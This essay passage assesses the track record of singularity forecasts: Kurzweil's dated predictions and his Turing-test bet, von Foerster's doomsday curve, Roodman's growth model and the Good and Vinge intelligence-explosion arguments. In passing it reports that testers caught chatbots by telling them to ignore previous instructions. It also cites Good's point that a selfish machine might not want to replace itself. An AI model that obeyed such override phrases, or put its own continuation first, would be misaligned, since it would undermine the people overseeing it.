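| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

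The volunteers' marks for a typical statement on the 2019 list had a standard deviation of about one point on the five-point scale. Disagreement of that size could turn a "true" into a "weakly true", but it can't account for the gap between 86% and 42%.

### Scoring single predictions

Five of the predictions received a flat "false" from every 2019 assessor who marked them, and all five were about virtual reality. Kurzweil expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes, and an artificial sense of touch to be "widely available and fully convincing". He thought people would often prefer virtual sex even when their partner was nearby. None of this is close to happening in 2026. He also predicted that three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes would be a common form of computer circuitry by 2019, but the industry still uses silicon.

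Kurzweil's prediction about privacy was one of the clear hits. He wrote that people in 2019 would protect themselves with nearly unbreakable encryption, but that databases would still record practically every move they made and privacy would remain a major political issue. The volunteers gave this an average of 1.4, where 1 means true. He also expected most of the world's computation to go to neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve by imitating mutation and selection). Genetic algorithms never became that important, and the share he gave was probably too high for 2019. But he was right about the rise of neural networks, which were out of fashion in 1999 and very widely used by 2019.

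Other predictions came true late, so whether they count as correct depends on how the scorer treats lateness. Kurzweil expected telephones that translate speech to be in common use by 2009. He conceded that nobody could buy one as of June 2009, but pointed out that several translation apps were on sale by December, one of which had topped the iPhone chart in Japan. A commenter who went back to Armstrong's results in 2020 thought that machine translation had become usable in ordinary conversation only in the previous few years, which would make the prediction about a decade late.

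He also forecast a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. One critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was a few years off. At the end of 2010 the fastest machine in the world had about an eighth of the predicted speed, but IBM's Sequoia, which reached that speed, went into service in 2012. As with his curve for computing power per dollar, a small error in the date produced a large error in the predicted level.

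The vague predictions are the hardest to score. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, citing iPods that people wore on their sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, which counts carrying a device as embedding it. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct after counting the printer on the desk and suggesting that each core of a processor is a separate computer.

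Rennie mainly objected to wording of this kind. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothes and surroundings. Taken literally, this was false. If he meant only that small devices would take over from desktop machines, he was right but hardly making a forecast, since that had already happened with the BlackBerry smartphone, which came out in 2002.

### Why the scores are so far apart

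Kurzweil's score depends partly on how the scorer divides his text into predictions. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true. A scorer who counted it as one prediction would probably have marked it false.

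The way a scorer divides a text into predictions can also unintentionally favour the forecaster. Suppose a book contains two passages of four statements each, and in each passage the last three statements depend on the first. One passage comes true and the other fails. Counting every statement gives 4 out of 8, or 50%. But a scorer who counts the four successes separately and the failed passage as one mistake gets 4 out of 5, or 80%.

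Splitting probably explains only a small part of the gap for 2009. Armstrong counted 172 statements, 25 more than Kurzweil's second count. If all 25 were misses and the assessors agreed with Kurzweil about the other 147, the hit rate would still be 127 out of 172, or 74%. The assessors' rate was 42%, so they must have disagreed with him about many individual statements, mostly over what "common" or "typical" means and whether arriving late counts.

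Some of those disagreements may be about facts. Kurzweil follows new products closely, so he may overestimate how widespread they are, and volunteers may never have heard of devices that were on sale. One commenter suggested a good test: showing volunteers Kurzweil's defence of each prediction and seeing how many change their marks. The case of three-dimensional chips suggests that his defences wouldn't justify his full score. Kurzweil insisted that such chips were in common use by 2009, but Rennie cited a market survey's forecast that they would have only about 6% of the semiconductor market outside memory by 2015.

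Both lists also contain far fewer independent predictions than statements. The five unanimous misses about virtual reality all depended on much the same technology, and several of Kurzweil's hits for 2009 depended on portable devices getting smaller. One good or bad judgement about hardware can therefore change the hit rate by several percentage points.

Even if everyone agreed on Kurzweil's hit rate, it would not show how much skill his predictions took. The volunteers' highest-rated statement for 2019 was that the human underclass would still be an issue, and it counted as much as any prediction about machines. Armstrong defended that prediction on the grounds that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. He thought most people's predictions from that year would have scored a lot worse than Kurzweil's. He may well be right, but there is no way to check, because nobody asked a comparison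 group to forecast the same things in 1999. The section "How often long-range technology forecasts come true" covers comparisons with other forecasters' lists.

### What he gets right

Kurzweil deserves credit for putting dates on so many of his predictions, which few forecasters do. His first book on the future, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, came out in 1990. According to Kurzweil, it predicted that a worldwide communications web would appear in the 1990s and that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

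Rennie objects that the online society was not an original idea, because the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. He is right about originality, but the newspaper article he cites for the Minitel figure also said that the vision of such a society had "proved illusory" in the United States. Kurzweil correctly predicted it for the 1990s despite a decade of commercial disappointment.

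Kurzweil often picks the right direction, but his dates are usually too early, and more so over twenty years than over ten. This record contradicts Diamandis's stronger claim that Kurzweil has been right about when things would happen as well as whether they would. Kurzweil can't really dismiss these errors as unimportant, because he says he took up forecasting after noticing that most inventions fail through bad timing. As Rennie points out, anyone who had launched a product that relied on self-driving cars or everyday speech translation by 2009 would have been in trouble.

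The commenter who revisited the list in 2020 noticed that Kurzweil overestimated change in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Several software predictions that came true around 2019, such as live captions for conversations, would have been hard to make in 1999 by extrapolating from the trends of the time.

If Kurzweil is ten years early, most of the 2019 list should be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, most of it should be true by 2039. Armstrong suggested scoring the list again in both years. Kurzweil also forecast, thirty years ahead, that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. A ten-year delay would move that date to 2039, and doubling the wait would move it to 2059, but both dates now look too pessimistic.

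### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil published this forecast in 1999, and it is his most important one because the Singularity depends on it. In РИА Новости's profile, he recalls that it alarmed people and that Stanford held a 1,000-person conference to discuss it. The participants thought it would happen, but in about a hundred years rather than thirty. This is his own recollection, but his date was clearly far earlier than most experts expected.

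Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has become more demanding. In 2010 he described it as a prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by that year, meaning that judges who exchanged text messages with it would be unable to tell it from a person. He now speaks of AGI, which he defined on a podcast in January 2026 as expertise in thousands of fields combined with the ability to connect insights across them. In the RIA Novosti profile, AGI means the ability to do every human job and task better and faster than people can. A computer could meet one of these standards years before another.

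In mathematics, AI now produces results faster than people can check them, which is well beyond what most people would have called human level in 1999. The "any job" standard is still some way off, because much work is physical and, as Bostrom noted this year, AI systems could not yet learn continually on the job. Kurzweil seems to agree. In the podcast interview excerpted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said that many things would "remind us of AGI" in 2026 but that people would not be convinced until 2027, 2028 or 2029.

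Kurzweil's 2029 forecast for AGI already looks very good compared with the one he remembers the Stanford participants making. If AGI in the strict sense took until 2035, he would be off by six years on a thirty-year forecast, and they would be off by more than sixty. He was partly lucky, since the software came by a different route from the one he favoured and the hardware came later than he expected. Still, a forecaster who discounted the date because of his record on virtual reality would have done worse than one who accepted it.

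### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

The forecast has one formal test, a bet that Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, made with Kurzweil in 2002 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first wager on Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) lists stakes of $20,000, which go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

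Alan Turing left most details of his test open, so the two bettors wrote their own rules. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), a committee of three appoints three judges and three human contestants, or "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text message for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours across the three judges. The computer and the foils may invent their life stories.

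The judges then decide whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and rank the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges think it is human.
2. Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three foils.

The second condition makes the test hard even for a perfect imitator. Suppose the judges cannot tell the computer from the people, so each ranks the four candidates at random and calls the lowest one the machine. Half the time, the computer's median rank is 3 or 4, and it passes. If its median is 1, it fails. If its median is 2, which has a probability of 22/64, it passes only with certain combinations of the foils' ranks, which add 4/64 to its chance of passing. Its overall chance is 36/64, or 56%.

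A session consists of at least three such trials, but the published rules do not set the number the computer has to pass. The perfect imitator would pass at least one of three 92% of the time, at least two 59%, and all three 18%. The committee has to settle the remaining details, and its choice of this number could decide the bet.

Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor is still open. Kurzweil or any member of the committee can call for an early session if they pay for it, and the last one is due in 2029. In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that a chatbot, Eugene Goostman, had passed the Turing test, but Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reports that Kurzweil did not claim the money. Forecasters on Metaculus gave him an 85% chance in October 2025, in answer to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*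 (Barnett, 2020). A prediction market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, put his chance at 60% in July 2025. Both estimates are more than a year old.

Kurzweil has also said how he would regard a near miss. In a film he made, an AI character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would then win the money, but argues that his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor thinks he is wrong by centuries, if a machine ever passes at all. This is a reasonable way to judge whose picture of the future was better, but it replaces the bet's 2029 deadline with an approximate date.

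### Computers that have passed a Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2025), two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that AI had passed a shorter version of the test. They had people chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and then choose which was the human. They ran the experiment with 126 students and again with 158 paid online participants, for a total of 1,023 games.

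People picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that the researchers included to check that people were paying attention, fooled them in 23% of games. GPT-4.5 got its 73% when the researchers told it to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. It got 36% when they told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human.

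Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen (2026) added an experiment with fifteen-minute games to *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. GPT-5 won 59% of these games, and LLaMa-3.1 again won 56%. The researchers used GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so GPT-5's lower win rate compared with GPT-4.5's does not show that longer conversations make machines easier to identify.

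These experiments are much easier for a computer than the bet would be:

| | Kapor's bet | The San Diego experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Length of interview | 2 hours | 5 or 15 minutes |
| Human rivals | 3 | 1 |
| Judges | 3, chosen by the committee | students and paid online participants |
| Standard for passing | both conditions above | chosen as the human about as often as the real person, or more |

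The length of the game and the choice of judges probably matter most. In the five-minute games, most interrogators made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The interrogators best at spotting the machine typed nonsense or tried standard tricks, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. A committee can choose judges who know these tricks, and two hours gives them plenty of time to try them. Jones and Bergen propose testing experts and running games of an hour or more.

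On the other hand, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are well behind today's best systems. Nobody seems to have tried hard to build a model for the bet, and the researchers got their results with little more than a page of instructions. A developer who trained a system specifically to pass for human over two hours would have a good chance of succeeding by 2029.

The experiments do settle an older forecast, which came true more than twenty years late. Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that imitate particular people, points out that this was a prediction and not his standard for passing. It also describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted with a stranger for two minutes. When the stranger was a bot, they recognised it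 only 60% of the time. In San Diego, interrogators facing GPT-4.5 were right 27% of the time.

Passing the Turing test is now weaker evidence of human-level intelligence than Kurzweil and Kapor assumed in 2002. Benjamin Bergen, one of the two researchers, says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", because machines already answer many questions faster and better than people. GPT-4.5 did well partly by making human mistakes. Kurzweil could therefore lose the bet even if superhuman machines are common, because they don't seem human, or win it with a machine that imitates people well but can't do most jobs.

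### Nanobots and longer lives

Two of Kurzweil's other forecasts are dated soon afterwards. The first is that in the early 2030s, robots the size of molecules will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect the cortex to computers in the cloud. Researchers are studying tiny devices that carry drugs to particular parts of the body, but as Mediafax notes, nobody has demonstrated the brain connection.

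The second forecast is about ageing. According to Origo's *Megvan a dátum* (2026), Kurzweil expects that by the early 2030s medicine will add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so that someone who keeps up with treatment would on average stop getting closer to death. His admirers call this longevity escape velocity. In the РИА Новости profile, he says people will solve the problem of ageing within five to ten years.

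In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. The actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. US life expectancy at birth has risen by only about two years in total since 2000. By 2016, Kurzweil was giving 2029 as the date, 18 years after his original deadline of 2011.

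Kurzweil can answer that medicine now has AI, which it did not have in 2011, and that computers will soon simulate biology well enough to test treatments in days. AI may well speed up drug discovery greatly, but it would still take years of human trials to find out whether a treatment makes anyone live longer. A device inside the brain would also need long safety trials. Even if AI designed both this year, the early 2030s would be a tight deadline.

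These two forecasts matter for 2045 because Kurzweil's Singularity is a merger of people and machines, which he expects the nanobots to bring about. Human-level AI in 2029 would confirm his record on software, where he has done best. But the merger also needs tiny hardware that works inside living brains, and his dates have most often been too early in hardware and biology.

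## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date: von Foerster's 1960 forecast

Kurzweil's fitted curve gives a finite number for every year, so he had to choose a threshold to get a date from it. Some earlier forecasters took the date from the curve itself. Two of their dates have just passed. The historian Henry Adams gave 2025, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois gave 13 November 2026 as the day the world's population would become infinite.

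### Henry Adams and the year 2025

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), Adams measured progress by coal. He estimated that the power people got from the world's coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. To check this, he took the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ocean steamer and halved it for every ten years back to 1835. The result was 234 horsepower, which he thought close enough.

This is ordinary exponential growth and has no end date. Adams still concluded that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control "unlimited power". He also thought nothing could stop the trend, because a law of acceleration "cannot be supposed to relax its energy to suit the convenience of man". He pointed out that scientists of the 1850s had wrongly expected growth to level off.

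The dates come from a second essay, finished in January 1909 and included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. Adams divided history into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. If the Mechanical Phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the Electric Phase should last about 17 and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase of about four years would then bring human thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted until 2000 instead, the same calculation puts that limit at about 2025. The "straight line to infinity" that Fisher and Severini quote belongs to a companion calculation, in which Adams squared the speed of each phase to get the next: 6, 36, 1,296. The next term is about 1.7 million, which is large but finite.

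The rule gives a different date if the phases are measured in months instead of years. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60 months, or five years, so thought would have reached its limit in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. Even in years, repeated square roots never fall below 1, so the phases would go on forever, each eventually lasting a little over a year. The series ends only because Adams stopped after two more phases. He did say that finding the right formula was a job for physicists, and he thought the outcome might just as well be a long stationary period as control of cosmic forces.

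### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, had real data and a mechanism. They began with

dN/dt = a·N,

where N is the number of people and a is the yearly growth per person. In most species a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food. The result is an S-curve, and biologists had found good examples in fruit flies kept in milk bottles. The three authors argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A large, well-connected population acts more and more like a single player in a game against nature, so its living conditions improve as it grows. They therefore let a rise with N:

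a = a₀·N^(1/k).

Putting this into the first equation gives

dN/dt = a₀·N^(1 + 1/k),

which is the general growth equation with an exponent of about 2 if k is close to 1. Its solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

Here K is a constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. The authors called it "doomsday".

To find the constants they collected 24 estimates of world population reaching back to the time of Christ, after discarding any that seemed to have been copied from one another. The best fit was

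N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

with a typical error of 7% for the population figures and a margin of 5.5 years either way for the date. The fraction 0.87 of a year falls on 13 November, a Friday in 2026.

With k so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. In 1960, 67 years remained, so the next doubling would take about 34 years, the one after it 17, and the one after that 8.

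Von Foerster and his colleagues also tested how much the doomsday date would have shifted if the forecast had been made earlier. Using the same formula and the population figures available to him, Charlemagne would have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought their own forecast was accurate to within about ten years, because they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last data point. But that 4% is a share of the years since Christ, and under their formula the population had to grow from three billion to infinity in that time.

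The formula also fails when run backwards. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimated date for the beginning of the universe. Von Foerster and his coauthors noticed this and explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back. The formula must fail going forwards too, because women can have only so many children in a lifetime. Critics soon made this objection, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

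### How the curve did

The table compares the formula with the UN's estimates. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which reproduces the UN's numbers, gives the last figure.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |
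| July 2026 | 480 | 8.3 | 270% |

The forecast was excellent for over thirty years. IBTimes UK notes that it did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date, the population was still slightly above the forecast. By 2000 the formula's figure was 12% too high, and by 2020 it was more than three times the actual population. For 12 November 2026 it gives about 62 trillion people, or roughly two square metres of land each.

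Growth rates would have revealed the problem much sooner than population totals. Roodman (2020) observes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. From about 1980 the formula required faster growth than the world has ever had. The totals didn't show this at the time because the actual population was well above the curve in the 1960s and stayed above it until the mid-1990s.

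The growth slowed because people had fewer children, as von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family. The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* gives the UN's figure of 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. In most countries, couples chose smaller families without the laws and heavy taxes that von Foerster and his colleagues had in mind.

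Demographers now disagree about when the world's population will start to shrink. The UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to UN DESA's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024). A newer paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick puts the peak in 2056 and estimates that world fertility is already below the level needed to replace each generation, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). The economists warn against treating 2026 as the exact year fertility fell below replacement, because the margin of error is larger than the gap between the two rates, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*.

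Von Foerster and his co-authors wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death." They expected food production to keep pace with the population for at least three more generations, and so far it has.

### A joke about the date, a warning about the trend

The paper gave an exact date for doomsday, a Friday the thirteenth, with a margin of 5.5 years. The precision was evidently a joke, and Roodman reads it as one. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe people would really breed without limit, and was using the equation to get attention for birth control.

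The argument behind the joke was serious. Its authors defended their mathematics in earnest when mathematicians and demographers wrote in to call the paper absurd, according to HeadTopics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026). Others also took it seriously. In 1963, a chemical industry witness cited the coming population explosion to a Canadian parliamentary committee as a reason to allow pesticides, and the equation came up again in a 1971 abortion case at the US Supreme Court.

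The forecast was conditional. According to its subtitle, the population will approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown" over the previous two thousand years. It didn't, so the forecast can be defended as never wrong. But any failed extrapolation can be defended this way, and whether the growth would continue was the only part that needed forecasting.

### What the good fit was worth

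The margin of 5.5 years measures how far the data scatter around one formula. It leaves out the choice of formula and data, which matter more. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) fits a simpler hyperbola, with k equal to 1, to economist Angus Maddison's historical population estimates. This curve also follows the past closely, but it reaches infinity in 2044, almost 18 years after von Foerster's date. The same paper's hyperbola for world economic output reaches infinity in 1979. The paper finds that population stopped following its hyperbola around 1963 and that output moved to a slower path around 1950.

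Willms added the data since 1960 and found that they no longer supported the formula. He tried to repair it by fitting curves with five adjustable constants and a ceiling, which gave him a maximum population for the planet. A more flexible curve will nearly always fit better, and his ceiling could be as far off as the one Modis set for internet adoption.

The 1960 fit is still decent evidence that something like the paper's mechanism operated for most of history, in which more people had more ideas, better methods fed more people, and growth sped up. But the fit could not show how long each link would last. The steadiness of the predicted date did not make the forecast much safer either. The estimate had been converging for over a thousand years, from an error of 300 years in Charlemagne's time to 30 in Napoleon's, yet the population growth rate peaked within a decade of the paper's publication.

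### When births stopped following output

Economists explain the long acceleration of world output with much the same loop. One person can use an idea without taking it away from anyone else, so a larger population can produce more ideas and everyone can use all of them. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that both population and output grew hyperbolically until the early 1970s, with output rising roughly as the square of population. When the population doubled, each person produced about twice as much above bare subsistence.

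Falling birth rates broke this loop. Until recently, more output meant more food, more surviving children and eventually more inventors. Once families stopped growing with their incomes, extra output made people richer without increasing their number. They could buy tractors to do the work of many farmhands, but this didn't add inventors. On this view, the fall in births prevented an economic singularity as well as the population one.

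This explanation fits two facts that seem to conflict. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, yet growth in world output accelerated enormously over the past 10,000 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth theory and the change in family size together account for both. In a forum post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, he adds that steady growth since 1880 is what we should expect if ideas get harder to find, because the population must then grow just to keep the growth rate steady.

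It also suggests how the acceleration could resume. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, money can again add researchers, and much faster than raising children does. Output pays for AI, AI produces ideas, and ideas raise output. The AI wouldn't have to be cleverer than people, as long as it could do most of what they do and more could be built at a reasonable cost. AI that transformed only a few fields, the outcome Quiggin finds slightly more plausible, would speed up only part of the loop.

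### Roodman's 2047

David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to extrapolate the loop. He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with $1.6 billion in 1990 prices (4 million people living on $400 each) and ends in 2019 with about $74 trillion.

Roodman uses a toy economy to show where the explosion comes from. It has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Suppose every input doubles over a generation. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input gains four units instead of one and rises from 2 to 6. Output reaches 36, and one more round takes it to 1,764.

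Standard growth models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever people spend on research. Roodman thinks their inventor, Robert Solow, in effect built steady growth into the model. Solow joked about theories in which a quantity would "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

Unlike von Foerster's model, Roodman's includes random shocks to the economy, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry into later years. He hoped this would make an infinite economy possible but avoidable. But when he fitted the model and ran it forward thousands of times from 2019, the estimated chance of never reaching infinity was about 1 in 10^69. The median year for reaching it was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

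The tiny probability is the least believable number in the work. Roodman explains that it accounts for the randomness of history and the uncertainty in the model's constants, but assumes that the model has the right form. There are signs that it doesn't. Actual output would fall evenly across the range of simulated outcomes if the form were right, but it was above the 90th percentile at three dates in a row (1820, 1870 and 1913) and low at all four dates since 1990. The model therefore misses both the suddenness of the Industrial Revolution and the recent slowdown. When Roodman started the simulations in 10,000 BCE, the median year of explosion was 1527.

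One participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of these forecasts, argued that periods of slow acceleration tend to persist, which Roodman's model omits for simplicity, and that the world has been in one for decades. The commenter guessed that allowing for this would delay the explosion by at least 20 to 40 years, which would put the median somewhere between 2067 and 2087.

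Roodman doesn't expect infinite output in any year. New inventions take time to spread, and this delay is enough to keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might soar or crash, and he considers AI the most plausible route to another burst of growth. He also says that some earlier slowdowns ended in a burst of innovation, but that nobody can be sure whether this one will.

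Roodman's median year is still 2047 in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026). He now presents the model as an outside view, a base rate drawn from history, to set against the ordinary expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. This is a good use for the model, but the base rate comes from one economy with only one history, and the forecast depends heavily on whether the last sixty years were a pause or a permanent change.

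### Looking for signs of an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics, asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) what the economy should look like shortly before growth takes off, rather than extending the curve. He defined the singularity as the point at which growth passes 20% a year. If computers and software can increasingly replace workers, then as that point approaches, productivity should grow faster, a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital, and information technology should become a larger part of that capital.

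Nordhaus devised six tests of whether the singularity was near. Four were negative or ambiguous, and the two positive ones showed only slow change. Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and at that rate it would take until roughly 2100 to reach 80%, the level at which growth became explosive in his simulation. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and kept that conclusion when the paper appeared in a journal in 2021.

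The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* revives the exercise with monthly updates. It follows 12 indicators for the United States, including three of Nordhaus's six. On 1 July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall.

| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
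| Capital easily replaces labour | ambiguous | not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | negative | neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | positive, but slow | strong |
| Capital is growing faster than output | negative | not tracked |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | positive, but slow | strong on one measure, mild on two |
| Official figures miss a surge in productivity | negative | not tracked |

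The lab dropped the test based on the ratio of capital to output because an explosion could push the ratio either way. The ratio might rise at first, if machines multiply before they raise output much, but it should fall later as each machine produces more and more. One of Nordhaus's negative results is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed.

The evidence the lab calls "strong" is also weaker than it sounds. The lab compares each indicator with simulations that hold its trend flat from 2010, and calls the evidence strong if the indicator is above 95% of them. A share that has kept rising at its old pace can pass this test, and the lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing a historical upward trend. Random variation alone would put about two of the 12 indicators in the mild or strong groups. The actual number, six, is clearly higher, but several of the six measure overlapping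 kinds of investment. Computers' share of equipment spending has also only returned to its early-2000s level.

The indicators that would matter most, growth in output and productivity, are neutral. In February, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a more optimistic view, based on a doubling of productivity growth in 2025. By July, the lab's tracker showed no break from recent levels. Productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, so neither reading is strong evidence.

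Participants in the forum discussion thought Nordhaus's method no more trustworthy than Roodman's, since it relies on a few decades of data and strong assumptions about how technology affects the economy. Extending capital's share in a straight line to 2100 is also an extrapolation, and a sudden advance in AI would change the trend. The tests are more useful for checking new data as they arrive. Davidson calculates that Roodman's model gives an even chance that world output will be growing by 30% a year by 2043. To stay on the simple curve Roodman fitted to his data, output would have to grow by an average of 11% a year between 2019 and 2037. Growth that fast would almost certainly show up in official statistics, even if they don't capture other changes well.

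## Vinge and the argument that smarter machines will build smarter machines

Von Foerster and Roodman extended curves that described humanity as a whole. Another argument for the Singularity starts instead from a single invention, a machine that is better than people at designing machines. I. J. Good, a British statistician, set out the argument in the 1960s. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, later used it to claim that the Singularity was inevitable.

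### Good's last invention

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because our ancestors had evolved over billions of years and the human form had taken only about a million. After that, he expected, engineers could probably build a machine with the potential of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate it, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively, meaning faster than it ever had.

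His better-known version is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which he finished in 1964. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave people far behind.

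The third step almost follows from the definition, but the fourth does not. A machine that can design a better one might design one that is only slightly better, or might never try. Good noticed the second problem in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

Good was much more confident that an ultraintelligent machine would cause an intelligence explosion than that one would be built. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978, but he thought it only "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. In the later paper he considered an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, but none had been built by either date.

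### Vinge's four routes

Vinge dropped most of this caution. In 1983 he wrote in the magazine *Omni*, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," a passage reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. Fisher and Severini call the essay the first published claim that the Singularity is inevitable. Vinge was surer of the outcome than of the technical process, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important".

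Ten years later, in a paper for a NASA symposium, he did describe the process. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave four possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Computers become superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
- People become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent themselves.
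- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, later called the number of routes one of the strongest arguments that the Singularity was likely. By then he had replaced biology on his list with "Digital Gaia", a fine mesh of sensors and processors built into everything people make. He estimated that hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on one of these routes, many without knowing it.

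Vinge's four routes are related, so having several of them improves the odds less than it would if they were independent. He wrote in 1993 that three of them depended on better hardware, and later added that the fourth did too, indirectly. If four unrelated routes each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. If there is also a 20% chance that some shared obstacle blocks them all, the total falls to 0.8 × 94%, or 75%. Adding more routes would bring it closer to 80% but never above.

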